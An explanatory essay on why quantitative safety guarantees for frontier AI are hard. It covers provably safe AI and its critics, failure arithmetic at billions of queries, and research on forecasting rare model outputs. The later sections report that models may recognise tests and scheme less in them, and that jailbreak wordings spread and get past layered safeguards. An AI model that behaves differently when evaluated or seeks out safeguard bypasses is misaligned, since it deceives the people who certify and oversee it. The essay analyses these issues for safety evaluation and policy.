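A small probability of failure may offer little protection against an opponent that can search for the failure. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that a malicious AI will very likely find the weaknesses of any system that hasn't been proven safe. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check a proof with little computation. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that by "provable" he means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that the evidence would persuade a judge.

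Their plan has three main steps:

1. Use AI to discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. Have AI write these as ordinary code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification.
3. Build computers, drones, laboratory machines and other hardware that refuse to act without such a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the code people eventually deploy will generally not be a neural network, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They propose replacing today's frontier models, so their argument doesn't show that anyone can give an exact guarantee for those models. Nobody has publicly converted a frontier model into verified code.

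Critics doubt that the proofs would hold in the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving biological designs safe would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, partly because developers who gave up such AI couldn't compete. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes similar doubts, including that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant.

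*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, describes Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's critiques as the most substantive its writer knows of. Defenders of formal verification reply that critics have attacked a harder task than the one proposed. For example, a DNA synthesis machine only has to refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved database or committee, not predict what a virus would do in a human body. Engineers may be able to prove that the machine refuses every unsigned sequence.

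This is a good reply for DNA synthesis, but it moves part of the uncertainty to whoever approves the sequences. If the committee approves a dangerous one by mistake, the machine will make it and still meet its specification. The hardware is another weak point, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical effects in their chips. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building proofs on tamper-resistant parts.

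The approach also works best where any harmful action has to go through a machine that can block it. If a model persuades someone to send money to a fraudster, the harm depends on that person's judgement, which engineers can't check with a proof checker.

### One in a million at a billion queries a day

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that developers usually test models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that failed dangerously on one query in a million and received a billion a day would fail about 1,000 times a day, or once every 86 seconds.

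The failure rate has to fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per query for the expected number of failures to be one a year. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 1.1 trillion test queries without a failure, equal to three years of the service's entire traffic. Showing at the same confidence that the chance of any failure in a year is no more than 5% would take 58 years' worth of traffic without a failure.

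Most dangerous answers won't lead to a disaster, because the person asking may be merely curious, incompetent or unable to get the materials. If one in a million of the 1,000 daily failures led to a catastrophe, a catastrophe would occur about every 2.7 years. Developers of automated vehicles do a similar calculation for false braking, but they can use traffic data to measure the chances of harm. Nobody has comparable data on how often a dangerous answer leads to a catastrophe.

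Users can also repeat a request. If a model refuses it 99% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Forecasting failures that tests did not find

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. A model's answers are partly random, so a request that it has refused ten times may still work once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p, and forecast how high it will be for the worst request in a larger set:

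1. Measure p for each of, say, 1,000 test requests.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Fit a straight line that relates −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend it.

A straight line here means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 works once in a million attempts and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000, so the factor is two-thirds. If the line continues, the worst request in 100,000 will work 1.7% of the time, and the worst in a billion about 45% of the time.

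The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. They compared their method with a curve fitted to all the test requests instead of only the worst ones. In the table, an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

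| Quantity forecast | Average error, fit to the worst requests | Average error, fit to all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Like a normal curve fitted to every touchdown, the curve fitted to all the requests was inaccurate in the tail. It underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

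The new method is clearly better, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of at least 3,000. In one of the better settings, where the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. But a certifier who treated those forecasts as upper limits would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

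In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers to 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. Their forecasts for the worst request were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

In all these experiments, the larger set had at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test. A billion queries is a million times as many as 1,000 tests, and nobody has checked whether the straight line continues that far. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, but real users change their requests after seeing what the model refuses.

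### Estimating one in a billion

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tried to estimate even smaller probabilities using the network's internal calculations. Their language models had one, two and four layers, small enough that they could check the estimates by brute force. They gave each model random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often it would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

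Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. That many runs without the token would bound its probability at about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, well above all the true values. Wu and Hilton compared two ways to do better:

- Importance sampling looks for inputs that favour the rare token and corrects for having chosen them. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the search than in the original text, each appearance of the token counts as a thousandth.
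- Activation extrapolation uses the values inside the network just before it chooses a token. One version splits each set of values into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes that the parts are independent.

Importance sampling was more accurate, though both approaches beat ordinary sampling. A simpler method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

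To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the estimates for the rarest tokens could easily be wrong by half.

Importance sampling can also fail completely if the search finds no input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that gives a particular result, but the result's probability is easy to estimate if you treat the function as random. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't require finding such an input, which could matter if a model had a secret trigger.

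*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting the estimates to fit the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu introduced a scoring rule that can handle zeros. They also introduced an estimator that resembles the subset simulation used for landings but works with the network's internal values instead of its inputs.

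The best estimator depended on how the researchers weighted the errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. A certifier would probably prefer overestimates to underestimates, but neither method gives an upper limit with a stated confidence. The new estimator also relies on a distribution fitted to the internal values, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that a mismatch with the real distribution weakens its theoretical guarantee.

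All these estimates concern a single token in a very small model. A developer could block one dangerous word with a filter, but, as Wu and Hilton note, the failures that worry people involve long answers or sequences of actions.

### Why the landing precedent does not transfer

Regulators accept simulated probabilities for automatic landing under conditions that frontier AI mostly doesn't meet:

| Condition | Automatic landing | Frontier AI |
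|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Set runways and weather limits | Almost anything people ask, including uses they invent after release |
| Disturbances | Regulators provide models of wind and turbulence | No agreed distribution of requests, and some users try to cause failures |
| Target | One in a million landings for most events | No agreed failure probability |
| Fallback | The pilot can take over or go around | Filters and human review, which may miss the failure or act too late |

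Users look for a model's weak points, unlike the wind that disturbs an aircraft on autopilot. Because they all use the same model, a weakness that one person finds can quickly become a common failure. Suppose a certain wording gets past a model's safeguards half the time and normally appears in one query in a billion. It contributes 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the failure rate per query. If someone posts it online and 100,000 people try it the next day, the model will fail about 50,000 times. If the model receives a billion queries a day, the wording is now about 100,000 times as common as it was in the tests, so a bound based on the old mix of queries no longer applies.

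Developers can add separate safeguards, such as the multiple models Dalrymple and colleagues mention for detecting malicious requests. But an attacker who can keep trying will look for wording that gets past all of them, so independent mistakes are even harder to assume for these models than for cameras in the dark.

Unlike an aircraft, some AI models can also tell when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not be a fair sample of their behaviour in use. In the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Feakins and colleagues cite, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made them scheme less. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test.

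Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing would be 0.01%, so a campaign of 10,000 tests would have a 37% chance of finding no failures. If it found none, the zero-failure rule would bound the violation probability at 0.03%, although the true value is 1%. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

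Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could avoid having to build a convincing imitation of real use by defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might encounter after release. They could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. This would require much better estimators than those that exist for four-layer models, and a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

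### What developers and authorities ask for

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently capable systems to make safety cases with quantitative guarantees, like those made for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Current rules and company policies mostly use capability levels instead. Under the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023, for example, a model moves up a level if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Dalrymple and colleagues compare these levels with the safety integrity levels (SILs) used for machinery, but Anthropic's levels set no failure rate for its safeguards, whereas SIL 2 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

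The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and justify which tiers they consider acceptable. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The AI Act uses the amount of computation in training, rather than a probability, to identify models that may need extra precautions. Its duties for models with systemic risk begin above 10²⁵ operations, according to Levy and Perl.

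Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability, which would fill the gap in principle. But their certificate doesn't cover malicious attacks, which are much of the risk from frontier AI. They also cite evidence that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time when the wording changes slightly. Testing one wording of each request therefore provides weak evidence about other wordings, even if the developer runs the test thousands of times.

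A regulator could borrow a threshold from another industry, such as HSE's limit of one accident killing 50 or more people every 5,000 years. At a billion queries a day, that is one such accident in about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ queries. Showing this by sampling alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three times as many queries, or 15,000 years of traffic.

No authority appears to have set a maximum failure probability for a frontier model or accepted a developer's estimate of the model's failure probability as grounds for release. On the four-grade scale of acceptance, numerical guarantees for frontier AI still rank as proposals by researchers.
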